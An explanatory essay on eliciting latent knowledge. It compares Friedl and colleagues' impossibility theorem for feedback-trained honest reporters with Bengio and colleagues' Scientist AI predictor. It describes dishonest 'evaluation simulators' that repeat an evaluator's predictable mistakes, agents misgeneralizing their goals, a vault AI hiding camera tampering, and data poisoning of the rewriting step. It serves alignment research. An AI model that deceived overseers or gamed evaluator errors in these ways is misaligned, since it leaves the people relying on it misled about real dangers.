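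Suppose the weather AI's utility depends on the actual wind, and it learns that the wind gauge has jammed and now always reads "no wind". A robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements and from how windy it usually is. No real system adapts perfectly to every shift, so the results describe an ideal that real systems can at best approach.

A training strategy consists of an objective, a procedure for choosing the conditions and behavior that go into the dataset, and an algorithm that trains an initial agent on the dataset. It solves ELK if the trained agent is robustly capable and honestly answers questions about variables that are latent for the developers.

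### The honest answer as the best guess

To define honesty, Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams. One describes the world as it is, and the other describes the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer D = y to a question about Y is truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if no other value is more probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible value ŷ

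Here Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's model. An answer can be honest but false. Suppose a football referee has to call offside based on what the linesmen report. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time, the referee makes an honest but false call by following them on an occasion when they are wrong. The same happens if the referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and therefore overrules a correct report.

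This definition considers only the predictor's best guess, not its confidence. A predictor that puts the chance of tampering at 40% is honest when it answers "no tampering", and so is one that puts the chance at one in a million. A guard would want to know which probability the predictor had assigned. Friedl and colleagues recognize that one can also ask for a probability, which would require a different definition of honesty. They chose the best guess because language models usually assert things outright.

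The definition also assumes that the agent has a model of the world with definite probabilities. Friedl and colleagues do not say how to find that model inside a network, so their definition does not give developers a way to check for honesty.

### When honest answers are true

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. The agent's observations must always make one value of Y the most likely, and that value must almost always be the true one. This is as strict as requiring the observations to determine Y with probability 1. Above some level of capability, such an agent's best guess is always right, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones.

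The proof relies on an earlier theorem from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which showed that one can reconstruct the causes and probabilities at work in an environment from the behavior of an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts. The reconstruction algorithm mixes different shifts in varying proportions and finds the proportions at which the agent's best decision changes, which determine the probabilities. If the agent's expected utility is within δ of the best possible, the reconstructed probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The proof of Theorem 4.1 builds on this result in three steps.

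1. The observations settle Y, so in the true model the actual value of Y has probability 1.
2. The agent's model differs from the true one by at most a constant times δ, so the agent gives the actual value a probability of at least 1 − Cδ for some constant C.
3. Once Cδ is below ½, the agent considers the actual value more likely than all the others together, and that value is its best guess.

This argument interprets the model that one can reconstruct from an agent's behavior as the agent's beliefs, and that interpretation is not a theorem. The argument also inherits conditions from Richens and Everitt. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the other things that determine its score. A system that only labels or predicts can meet the second condition, but one that operates a vault does not. A later theorem extends part of the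 result to such systems. Even when both conditions are met, the result holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but never its average, so that no decision depends on it.

Rewarding true answers encourages honest ones even where Theorem 4.1 does not apply. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a bonus for each correct one. The referee then does best by always giving the call most likely to be correct, even though some of those calls will turn out to be wrong. Friedl and colleagues contrast ELK with auctions designed to make people bid what an object is worth to them. Such an auction works because the seller actually gives the object to the winner, whereas an AI system has to stay honest in deployment, where nobody checks or rewards its answers.

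### Two goals that training cannot separate

A system can behave differently after training from the way training rewarded it to behave. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to play a video game. According to the account of the experiment in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the agent earned its reward only by collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. The reward was correct throughout, but collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training.

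*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the failure as one in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In one of the paper's games, an agent gained points for apples, lost points when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, some of which had no monsters left by the end, did not make this mistake.

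More varied training solved the problem there because the designers could score the agent correctly in the new situations. With ELK, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator would answer differently only in situations that people judge wrongly.

Friedl and colleagues make this idea precise with two definitions. Training is ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if the same policies are optimal for both under every training condition. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, under some condition, every policy optimal for Ũ is far from optimal for U. By Lemma 1, if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the strategy may output any agent optimal for U in training, it may output one that pursues Ũ outside training.

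The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under all conditions and has an accurate model of the world. Because the training is ambiguous, this agent is also optimal for U in training, so the strategy may output it. Under the divergent condition, it still does as well as possible by Ũ and therefore badly by U, even though its model of the world is accurate.

Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The lemma is easy to prove because it assumes that the strategy is indifferent between all the agents that do perfectly in training, and it follows almost immediately that the strategy may output a bad one. They still have to show that training can fail to distinguish the goal of honesty from the goal of agreeing with an evaluator.

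### Mistakes that an agent can predict

Friedl and colleagues add a node E for the evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator makes its best guess about Y, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

An evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some question in training, the agent's observations make one answer most likely to be true and a different answer most likely to be approved. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. On such a question, a robustly capable agent gives the answer the evaluator is most likely to approve, because that answer has the highest expected reward, even though the agent's model of the world makes another answer more probable.

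Random labeling mistakes do not reward dishonesty the way systematic ones do. If a code reviewer mislabels one snippet in ten through inattention, the correct label is still the most likely one for any given snippet, so honest answers maximize an agent's expected reward. But if the reviewer always approves code with a certain timing fault, an agent that recognizes the fault gets more reward by calling the code correct.

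The theorem's claim about "every robustly capable agent" is limited in two ways. First, an agent counts as dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer, so the theorem allows for an agent that repeats the reviewer's mistake about timing faults and is honest about everything else. Second, the agent knows that the answer is wrong only if it is capable across a wide range of shifts, as the theorem of Richens and Everitt requires. An agent that does well only on the training data might have picked up the reviewer's mistaken belief and would then be sincere.

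Real networks are also less exact than the theorem's agents. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point to evidence that networks learn simple functions first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its errors. They add that a mistake with a simple pattern, such as siding with the user, is easy to learn and is often rewarded. A network may therefore correct scattered errors in its training labels but still learn systematic ones.

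### Faultless feedback

Theorem 5.2 instead assumes that the evaluator is right about every question in training and wrong about at least one outside it. The two utility functions are now as follows.

- U is 1 if the answer is the value of Y that the agent's observations make most likely.
- Ũ is 1 if the answer matches the evaluator's.

They reward the same answers throughout training but different answers where the evaluator is wrong. By Lemma 1, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

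Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns from an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct, and later has to judge code with bugs too subtle for the engineer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer labels 1,000 snippets correctly. Another 100 snippets have subtle bugs, and the engineer catches 20 of these and approves the other 80. Two reporters both detect all the bugs, but one reports them and the other answers as the engineer would. The table gives the number of answers that match the engineer's labels.

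| Snippets in the training data | Wrong labels | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 ordinary snippets | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| These and the 20 subtle bugs that the engineer catches | 0 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| These and all 100 subtle bugs | 80 | 1,020 | 1,100 |

The honest reporter finds all 100 subtle bugs, while the simulator reports only the 20 that the engineer catches. Adding those 20 to the training data leaves the reporters tied. Adding all 100 gives the simulator a clearly higher score, because the engineer marks the honest reporter wrong on the other 80. Theorem 5.1 covers this second case. If someone planted the bugs and so knew the right labels, training could include more of them, but the theorem would still apply as long as the evaluator was wrong under some condition that training left out.

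### What the result does and does not exclude

Theorem 5.2 shows that a strategy *may* produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. A strategy that did so once in a million runs would satisfy the theorem. Rewarding correct answers therefore cannot reduce the risk of a dishonest reporter to zero, but people who would accept a small risk need other evidence to estimate its size.

According to the abstract, the result covers any feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour". The theorem is narrower because it requires indifference, and a procedure that scores only behavior need not be indifferent. Shah and colleagues explain that when two functions are equally good, which one a network learns depends on chance and on the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some functions rather than others. The theorem would not apply to developers who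 knew that their procedure always led to the honest agent. Nobody has shown this for any procedure, and a bias toward simple functions could favor the simulator instead.

Harris and colleagues tried to use inductive bias by telling a model what kind of evaluator would judge it. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, one-digit additions with a user's proposed answer and asked it whether the answer was correct. The prompt also described how suggestible the evaluator was. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and endorsing it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility. After training the model, they told it that the evaluator could not be swayed at all. It then endorsed 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without the descriptions.

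The average combines six training runs that responded strongly to the description with three that barely changed. The test was also fairly easy, because the new description continued a pattern from training, where rejecting a wrong answer earned more whenever the stated figure was below 1. Training for ELK would have to extend such a pattern to an evaluator who knows things that no real evaluator knows.

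Strategies that look inside the network also fall outside the theorem. The penalties proposed in 2021 on a reporter's complexity or computation time can distinguish two reporters that give identical answers in training, so the objections to these penalties are still the breaker's counterexamples. Consistency checks use only the answers, but they add a term to the objective that Theorem 5.2 does not include. Lemma 1 would apply to them only if some dishonest reporter did as well on the checks as an honest one, and the breaker tried to construct such a reporter.

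Friedl and colleagues add that their results apply equally to systems that are not agents, such as the Scientist AI, the predictor that Bengio and colleagues study. The paper by Bengio and colleagues, which Ward also co-wrote, does not cite the theorem. There seems to be no published reply to the theorem as of early December 2026.

Finally, the proof assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly names one of them, so it does not address ontology mismatch. This makes Theorem 5.2 more striking, since honesty is not guaranteed even when no translation between ontologies is needed. But it limits Theorem 4.1. If the predictor has no variable for the diamond, the definition of honesty does not apply, and Friedl and colleagues leave open what an honest answer would be.

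## A predictor trained on true-or-false statements and what is proved about it

The SmartVault's predictor outputs footage, so people have to attach a reporter before they can question it. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that needs no reporter because it takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that the statement is true. This predictor is the core of a system called the Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the output is 0.05. A guard could also enter "Nobody touched the camera".

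*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the design in February 2025. That June, Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts its initial philanthropic funding at $40 million. In a November 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system could be safe without revealing everything it knew, as long as people could trust its confident answers. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues turned parts of this argument into definitions and proofs.

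### Facts and communication acts

People write to persuade and entertain as well as to inform, so a language model that learns to continue their text picks up their purposes and mistakes along with the facts. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, starts from the observation that even when a statement is false, it is true that a particular source made it. Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, for example, even though it does not.

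The Scientist AI would therefore learn only from records that are true. Before training, software rewrites each source as one of two kinds of record. A factual record gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or a proven result. A communication act records who said what, where and when.

Bengio and colleagues use the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record contains only the fact that the society's FAQ made this claim in 2025. The predictor has to estimate the probability that the Earth really accelerates upward, which is a separate statement that the data don't include as fact. The estimate should be close to zero because the claim conflicts with most of the other records.

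Repeating a claim then has less influence. If people flooded the internet with the words "the Earth is flat", an ordinary language model would become more likely to produce them, while the Scientist AI would mainly learn more about the people who write them.

Bengio called this rewriting "truthification" in the talk, and the later papers use the name "contextualization". Unless there is good reason to do otherwise, the software treats a source as a communication act, a category that includes tweets and claims in scientific papers. The names and dates in the records help the predictor learn which sources are reliable.

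Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and the published examples leave unclear which statements count as factual. One of their factual records is "The Earth orbits the Sun", which astronomers inferred from many measurements. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The distinction matters because the predictor has to treat every factual record as certain, so no contrary evidence can lower the probability of a false claim that enters the data as a fact. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and suggest checks on data quality and more frequent abstention where errors would be dangerous.

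### The posterior as the target

A language model learns to predict the next word. The Scientist AI's predictor should instead learn the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a statement is true given all the records. To define it, Bengio and colleagues begin with a prior, an assignment of probabilities before any data. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe how events in the world bring about other events, and it favors shorter programs. The data then shift probability toward the models that explain them best:

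P(y | x) = P₀(y | x, all the records)

Here P₀ is the prior, P is the posterior, y is the statement, and x is any context the user supplies, such as the vault's planned actions.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a communication act affects the posterior. Suppose a claim X has a prior probability of 0.5, and a fairly careful author would write X with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Once the author has written X, its probability is

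0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

An author who would write X with probability 0.9 in either case leaves it at 0.5, and so would a thousand such authors.

The training objective must be zero if the predictor's output equals the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates the posterior and its answers do not depend on the effects they will have. Usually, a system is called honest if it states what it believes. The two definitions would agree if training succeeded perfectly, because the network learns about the world only from its records and so could have no evidence that the posterior does not already take into account. But if training is imperfect, some part of the network's internal computation may be closer to the posterior than its output is, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge returns.

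The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone acts on its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game. To prevent this, the predictor trains on a fixed set of records that its answers cannot change. It can still forecast the effects of its answers if someone asks.

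A separate program, the scaffold, uses such forecasts to decide which answers to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to a harm the designers have listed, so the scaffold gives no answer.

### Explanations that include the truth of the claim

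Outside mathematics, code and measurement, most records are communication acts, such as "A wrote X". A predictor trained only to predict these might learn a great deal about what people say but very little about which of their claims are true. Bengio and colleagues therefore train a second network, the Explainer, to propose statements that might account for a record. For "A wrote X", the proposals must include "X is true" and may include others, such as "A earns money if people believe X". The predictor assigns a probability to each proposal, and training scores how well these probabilities account for the record.

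With "X is true" as the only proposal, the calculation is

Q(A wrote X) = Q(X) × Q(A wrote X | X) + Q(not X) × Q(A wrote X | not X)

where Q stands for the predictor's output. With the numbers used above, this gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Since A did write X, training tries to raise this total. One way to do so is to raise Q(X), because A is more likely to write X if it is true. In this way, training affects the predictor's answer to "X is true" even if no factual record ever mentions X.

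However, the equation does not determine Q(X). The total is also 0.6 if Q(X) is 0.1 and A writes X with probability 0.6 whether or not it is true. Excluding this possibility requires other records, such as what A wrote about other subjects, what other people wrote about X, and any relevant measurements. Bengio and colleagues expect explanations based on facts to be favored because a single fact can explain what many people wrote in different places and languages, while the predictor would otherwise need a separate explanation for each of them. This is plausible for a claim like "compound C is toxic", which many people have reason to test. It is less plausible for a claim that most people repeat from the same source. Bengio and colleagues list this expectation as an assumption that needs empirical testing.

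After training, the Explainer can also propose several sets of relevant statements for a question, and the system averages the predictor's answers across these sets. Bengio and colleagues compare a set of statements to a proof sketch. A mathematician with only a vague feeling about a conjecture may become much more confident after seeing a good sketch. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the network proposing explanations need not be trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates every statement it proposes. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful prover.

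### Asking what is true rather than what people would write

The records use different wording for facts and communication acts, and so can a user's questions. Suppose a thief has fitted a photograph perfectly over the vault's camera. A guard could submit either of two statements:

- "A person who watched this footage would write that nobody touched the camera."
- "Nobody touched the camera."

A predictor that had worked out the trick should assign the first statement a probability near 1 and the second a probability near 0. An ordinary language model doesn't separate the two in this way. It is trained to continue text as the writer did, so when asked about the camera, it may answer with what a person would say. The Scientist AI's objective has a separate correct probability for each statement, so a predictor that gave the same answer to both would have a higher loss.

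That holds for the ideal objective, but the predictor still has to learn what the factual wording means in areas where it has seen few factual records. Bengio and colleagues expect the Explainer to provide practice, and the way language builds sentences from familiar parts to help with the rest. For example, someone who understands "A wrote that the bridge is safe" and has seen factual records about other structures can understand "The bridge is safe". They also cite the language skills of existing models, but this evidence is indirect because they do not plan to start from a pretrained language model. It shows that a network can learn to use words well, but not that it will learn to distinguish facts from claims when trained on different data with a different objective.

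Questions about what people would do can also be phrased as factual statements, such as "An expert chemist would do Z next." Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore restrict the public to factual questions and also block questions about how agents would behave.

### Epistemic caution

A predictor with limited training will often differ from the posterior. The errors that worry Bengio and colleagues most are confident ones, and their definition of epistemic caution singles these out. For a chosen tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, the predictor fails on a question if

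Q > 1 − ρ/2 while P < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while P > ρ

With ρ = 0.1, a failure is an output above 0.95 where the posterior is below 0.90, or an output below 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.10.

| Output (Q) | Posterior (P) | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | No, because the posterior is above 0.90 |
| 0.94 | 0.20 | No, because the output is below 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.999 | No, because the output is not confident |
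| 0.03 | 0.15 | Yes |

The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the proportion of failures among users' questions approaches zero as training continues. As the table shows, this definition allows large errors as long as the output is not extreme. For example, a predictor that answered 0.5 to every question would meet the definition but give users no information.

Proposition 4.14 states that the Scientist AI's predictor is epistemically cautious. Its proof is short.

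1. In every failure, the output and the posterior differ by more than ρ/2. For ρ = 0.1, one is above 0.95 and the other below 0.90, or one is below 0.05 and the other above 0.10, so they differ by more than 0.05.
2. By Assumption 4.13, there is an error bound that shrinks to zero during training, and the proportion of questions on which the predictor's error exceeds this bound shrinks to zero too.
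3. At some point the bound falls below ρ/2. From then on, every failure is one of the questions on which the error exceeds the bound, so the proportion of failures must also shrink to zero.

The proposition therefore adds little to Assumption 4.13, which is that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions users ask. A predictor that comes to agree with the posterior on nearly all questions will seldom be much more confident than the posterior. Bengio and colleagues do not prove that any training procedure meets the assumption or estimate how much computation meeting it would take.

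The result also concerns proportions, so it doesn't guarantee any particular answer. A predictor that fails on 0.1% of questions will fail about 1,000 times in a million, and the vault's search for plans that look safe may pick out one of these failures. The assumption refers to the questions that arise in actual use, which could in principle include those that such a search produces. But it is then much harder to satisfy, because the search selects for the predictor's errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial questions from their guarantees.

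### Statements that follow from the data

A statement is deducible if the data determine whether it is true, so its posterior probability is exactly 0 or 1. For example, "This program prints 7" is deducible from the program's code, even if nobody has run it. For such statements, Bengio and colleagues use the predictor as a "confidence classifier", which outputs "true" if the probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise.

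Proposition 4.16 states that, on deducible statements about things observable in principle, the predictor's classifications approach those of an ideal posterior with unlimited data. The proof shows that as computation increases, the predictor approaches the posterior for the data it has, because the objective is zero only there. As data increases, this posterior approaches its limit, provided that the records eventually reveal as much about the world's causal structure as everything observable could.

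The first step needs more support, because gradient descent may not find an objective's best solution even when there is only one. Convergence is again an assumption, though the proof presents it as a consequence of the objective.

If the assumption holds, the proposition also covers statements that people cannot check. Bengio points out that developers can only supply examples of deductions they can make themselves. A powerful predictor might learn better ways to reason and correctly classify statements that no person could. This would be useful for mathematics and software, where the posterior is often 0 or 1.

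It does not help much with the vault. When the photograph fits perfectly, the footage is compatible with both a safe diamond and a stolen one, so "Nobody touched the camera" may not be deducible from the data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most statements are like this.

### Probability intervals

To extend the guarantee to uncertain events, Bengio proposes replacing claims about the events with claims about their probabilities. For example, the data may not settle whether a plan will cause harm. But the statement "The posterior probability that this plan will cause harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false given the prior, the data and the rules of probability, even if nobody has enough computing power to work out which.

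Bengio and colleagues develop this idea in Claim 4.18. Suppose the predictor's output is within δ of the posterior. Then

if l + δ < Q < h − δ, then l < P < h

If the predictor's error is at most 0.02, an output between 0.92 and 0.93 guarantees that the posterior is between 0.90 and 0.95. An output of 0.91 does not guarantee this, because the posterior could be as low as 0.89.

The interval has to be wider than 2δ, which limits what the predictor can establish about rare events. If the predictor's error may reach 0.02, a guard who accepts at most a 1% chance of tampering could never use it to approve a plan, since even an output of 0 would allow a posterior of 2%. If the error is at most 0.001, any output below 0.009 would be enough for approval.

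The guard therefore needs a bound on the error. Bengio and colleagues assume one that holds with high probability and shrinks with more computation, but they leave measuring it to future work. They prove their propositions but support their claims with informal arguments, and the interval result is a claim.

Alternatively, the guard could submit the interval statement itself to the predictor. An output of 0.97 would then mean that the predictor assigns a 97% chance to the posterior being in the interval. The predictor would be uncertain because it cannot carry out the full calculation. But the developers would need a way to train and test such answers, and they can calculate a posterior exactly only in small problems.

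Both methods give information about the posterior, which may mislead us about the vault. If a new kind of tampering has left no trace in the records, the posterior probability of tampering may be low even though someone has tampered with the camera.

### Trusting "true" and doubting "unknown"

Bengio describes the guarantee as asymmetric. People can rely on the system's answer when it confidently calls a statement true or false, but when it answers "unknown", it may have knowledge that it does not reveal. Bengio accepts that this does not solve ELK but argues that it is enough for safety, because people can refuse to act unless the system is confident that an action is safe. In the SmartVault, they would reject every plan for which the predictor did not confidently rule out tampering. Hidden knowledge might then lead them to reject some good plans, but not to lose the diamond.

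The proofs support a weaker conclusion because epistemic caution compares the output with the posterior, which can be wrong. With ρ = 0.1, an output above 0.95 shows only that the posterior is at least 0.90, except in the rare failures. Even if the posterior is well calibrated, up to one in ten of these confident answers could be false. To reduce this to one in a thousand, the guard would have to set ρ = 0.001 and accept only outputs above 0.9995.

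The proof of epistemic caution also does not produce the asymmetry, because Assumption 4.13 limits errors in both directions. If it holds, the predictor will rarely be confident where the posterior is not, but it will also rarely answer 0.5 where the posterior is 0.999. The case Bengio has in mind, where the system could deduce an answer but replies "unknown", occurs while the predictor is still far from the posterior. At that stage, the assumption does not rule out false confidence either.

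The talk gives a different argument for the asymmetry. The predictor learns from statements that are certainly true or false, so at worst it will generalize too narrowly and classify only what people could have deduced themselves. But a network can also learn something wrong from correct examples, as when a game-playing agent learned to go to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. More data and computation may correct such errors, which is why Bengio presents the guarantee as asymptotic. Such a guarantee doesn't show that a particular trained system errs only on the side of caution.

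Bengio and colleagues make more guarded claims in the paper than Bengio did in the talk, where he said that it is possible to build machines that are "completely trustworthy". They write that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions, and compare this with well-established theories that fail when new experiments test them under unfamiliar conditions. They also note that a network may make deductions internally that it never reveals, and that this would not count as a failure of epistemic caution. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper's argument as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

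### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Friedl and colleagues say their results cover the Scientist AI. An evaluation simulator here would be a predictor that treats "X is true" as meaning "a well-informed person would accept X". It could match every factual record in the training data, because people accepted all those records as facts. It could still give the wrong answer about a perfectly fitted photograph.

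Theorem 5.2 applies only to training that does not favor any of the agents that do equally well on the training data. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that only the posterior minimizes. If developers had such an objective and fully minimized it, they would get the posterior rather than the simulator, and the theorem would not apply. The two results are therefore compatible, but the papers differ on whether developers can have such an objective.

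The Scientist AI reports probabilities, whereas Friedl and colleagues define honesty for a system that gives only its best guess. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability that it actually assigns, but Friedl and colleagues point out that these rules need the true outcome. Reporting probabilities therefore does not solve the problem of tampering that nobody can detect, because nobody can supply the true outcome. One such rule penalizes a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 60% chance can then expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6, and a penalty of 0.40 for a forecast of 1.

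The objective therefore has to settle such questions by other means. Bengio and colleagues describe training as removing inconsistencies among the predictor's answers, the prior and the records. Consistency can help considerably, as the earlier example of a vault that stops only 1% of thieves shows. In that example, a harmless-looking feature of the vault's actions raises the chance of tampering from 1% to 49% without people knowing, and the diamond then looks safe about 50% of the time.

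Suppose the predictor gives the human answer and puts the chance of tampering at 1%. To remain consistent with the footage, it then has to say that an untouched camera shows a safe diamond about 49% of the time:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.49 ≈ 0.50

The predictor would be claiming that the feature makes the vault's real defenses work about half the time instead of 1% of the time. If anyone had inspected the room after enough of these runs, the records would contradict this claim and training would penalize it. Giving the human answer about tampering therefore leads to errors on other questions that people can check.

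If nobody ever inspected the room, all the records fit both the account that the feature helps the vault tamper with the camera and the account that it helps the vault stop thieves. The posterior still has a definite answer, because the prior favors whichever account is simpler given everything else in the data about cameras, memory and thieves. An objective that applied the prior correctly could therefore identify the posterior even here, though this would not guarantee that the posterior was right.

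A practical objective can only approximate this. No computer can check every causal model, so the developers cannot compare the predictor's output with the exact posterior on realistic questions. They can test only a sample of questions for consistency, and they must build the preference for simple models into a network that may have different biases. If two predictors score equally on the records, the sampled checks and the approximate prior, the training objective does not distinguish between them, which is the condition Theorem 5.2 requires. The network's biases then determine which predictor training produces, and they might favor the evaluation simulator.

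The Scientist AI improves on the strategies of 2021 by having a well-defined target that does not depend on what a human evaluator can see. Bengio and colleagues have not yet given an objective that reaches this target on questions that no data settle. Their requirement rules out the simulator by stipulation, and the theorem shows that a real training procedure would need something other than correct labels to rule it out.

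### Objections and tests

An audience member at Bengio's talk also suggested that an attacker who knew about the rewriting step could plant false information in the data. Bengio answered that text from an untrusted website would enter the data only as a communication act, not as fact or an instruction. He added that developers would need to secure the process that collects and labels the data. Bengio and colleagues accept that treating untrusted text as a communication act would not stop an attack on the rewriting software itself.

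Another person asked whether a system that predicts what agents would do can therefore act like one. Bengio agreed that someone could build an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do next. But the people who wrote the surrounding software would have to choose this deliberately, and they could avoid it by asking only about facts. When asked which part of the program might be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of unobserved statements might drift during training.

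The formal paper contains no experiments but proposes several. Testers could submit pairs such as "Compound C is toxic" and "Smith wrote that compound C is toxic" and check whether the predictor treats them differently. They could also check whether its answers stay the same when a statement is paraphrased or translated, and whether its answers to contradictory statements are consistent with each other. Some tests would use subjects on which the training data contained almost only communication acts, because the factual wording is most likely to fail there. Testers could also fine-tune an existing language model on rewritten data and compare its safety and reasoning with those of ordinary models. These tests could reveal a predictor that confuses truth with common opinion on questions people can answer, but a predictor that differed from the posterior only on questions beyond human knowledge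 could pass them.

Fornasiere and colleagues report that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scales. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions would cause harm and blocks those that are too risky.

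## What a guarantee over sentences leaves out

If every assumption behind the Scientist AI's accuracy results holds, its answers are close to the Bayesian posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. Even then, a guard who asks it about the SmartVault could fail to learn the truth for any of four reasons.

| What goes wrong | Example in the vault | What the guard hears |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor does not report what it knows | A hidden layer has worked out that a plan will put a photograph over the lens, but the result never reaches the output | "Unknown" |
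| No sentence expresses the belief | The predictor tracks a pattern of electric currents that comes before some thefts, and people have no words for the pattern | Nothing, because nobody can ask about it |
| The sentence means something else inside the predictor | "Someone tampered with the camera" has come to mean "an inspector would find signs of tampering" | "No", although the predictor has taken the photograph into account |
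| The data are insufficient | A new trick has left no trace in the records | "No", which is the predictor's honest estimate |

A guard who hears "unknown" can reject the plan, but this is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues measure the harm of releasing an answer relative to withholding it, and acknowledge that settings where withholding is risky need a separate analysis. For example, once a thief is inside the vault, a guard who rejects every plan loses the diamond.

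When the data are insufficient, no elicitation method helps, because the predictor has no further knowledge to elicit. The guard has to collect more data, for instance by walking into the room. Bengio and colleagues' argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by insufficient data.

Training could plausibly give an AI system beliefs that no sentence expresses. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) points out that a mouse's internal map of a place can be right or wrong about the world without being structured like a sentence. A full record of an AI system's thoughts might therefore need new notation. In the vault, however, people may be able to describe the effects of a pattern even if nobody can describe the pattern itself. For example, if certain currents come before thefts, the guard can ask whether the diamond will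 still be in the room in an hour.

That question helps only if the predictor interprets its words as the guard does. If nobody has ever observed whether a statement is true, the predictor's interpretation can be matched to what people mean only through the statement's connections with the rest of the data.

### Semantic anchoring

Bengio and colleagues argue that these connections are strong, and call the effect semantic anchoring. If the sentence "A photograph covers the lens" is true, it helps to explain a guard's report in English, a technician's report in French, a low reading from a light sensor and a later bill for removing tape. It also has to fit what it implies, such as "Something covers the lens", and conflict with what contradicts it. A network that gave the sentence a private meaning would need a separate explanation for each record. Training favors compact explanations, so the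 private meaning would have to predict something better to make up for its extra complexity. Words anchored in this way should also keep their meaning in sentences the network has never seen.

When the evidence doesn't settle what a sentence means, the predictor should become less confident instead of choosing one reading. Suppose a plan moves the diamond from its pedestal to a safe inside the vault, and a guard asks whether the diamond is "in its place". The predictor gives a weight of 0.7 to the reading "inside the vault", under which the probability of yes is 0.99, and 0.3 to "on the pedestal", under which it is 0.01. The combined probability of yes is about 0.70, which gives the guard a reason to ask a more precise question.

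Bengio and colleagues want developers to test this assumption. They propose tests that use paraphrases, translations, minimal pairs (which contrast a fact with someone's claim about it) and entailment. In the vault example, an entailment test would check that "Someone taped a photograph to the camera" never gets a higher probability than "Someone touched the camera". Developers could also read samples from the Explainer to see whether the samples actually rely on facts about the world.

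These tests should catch a single sentence whose meaning no longer fits with that of related sentences. They are less likely to catch a shift that affects every sentence in the same way. In an evaluation simulator, for example, each factual sentence might mean "a careful inspector would accept this". An inspector who accepts a sentence also accepts its paraphrases, translations and implications, so most of the tests would pass.

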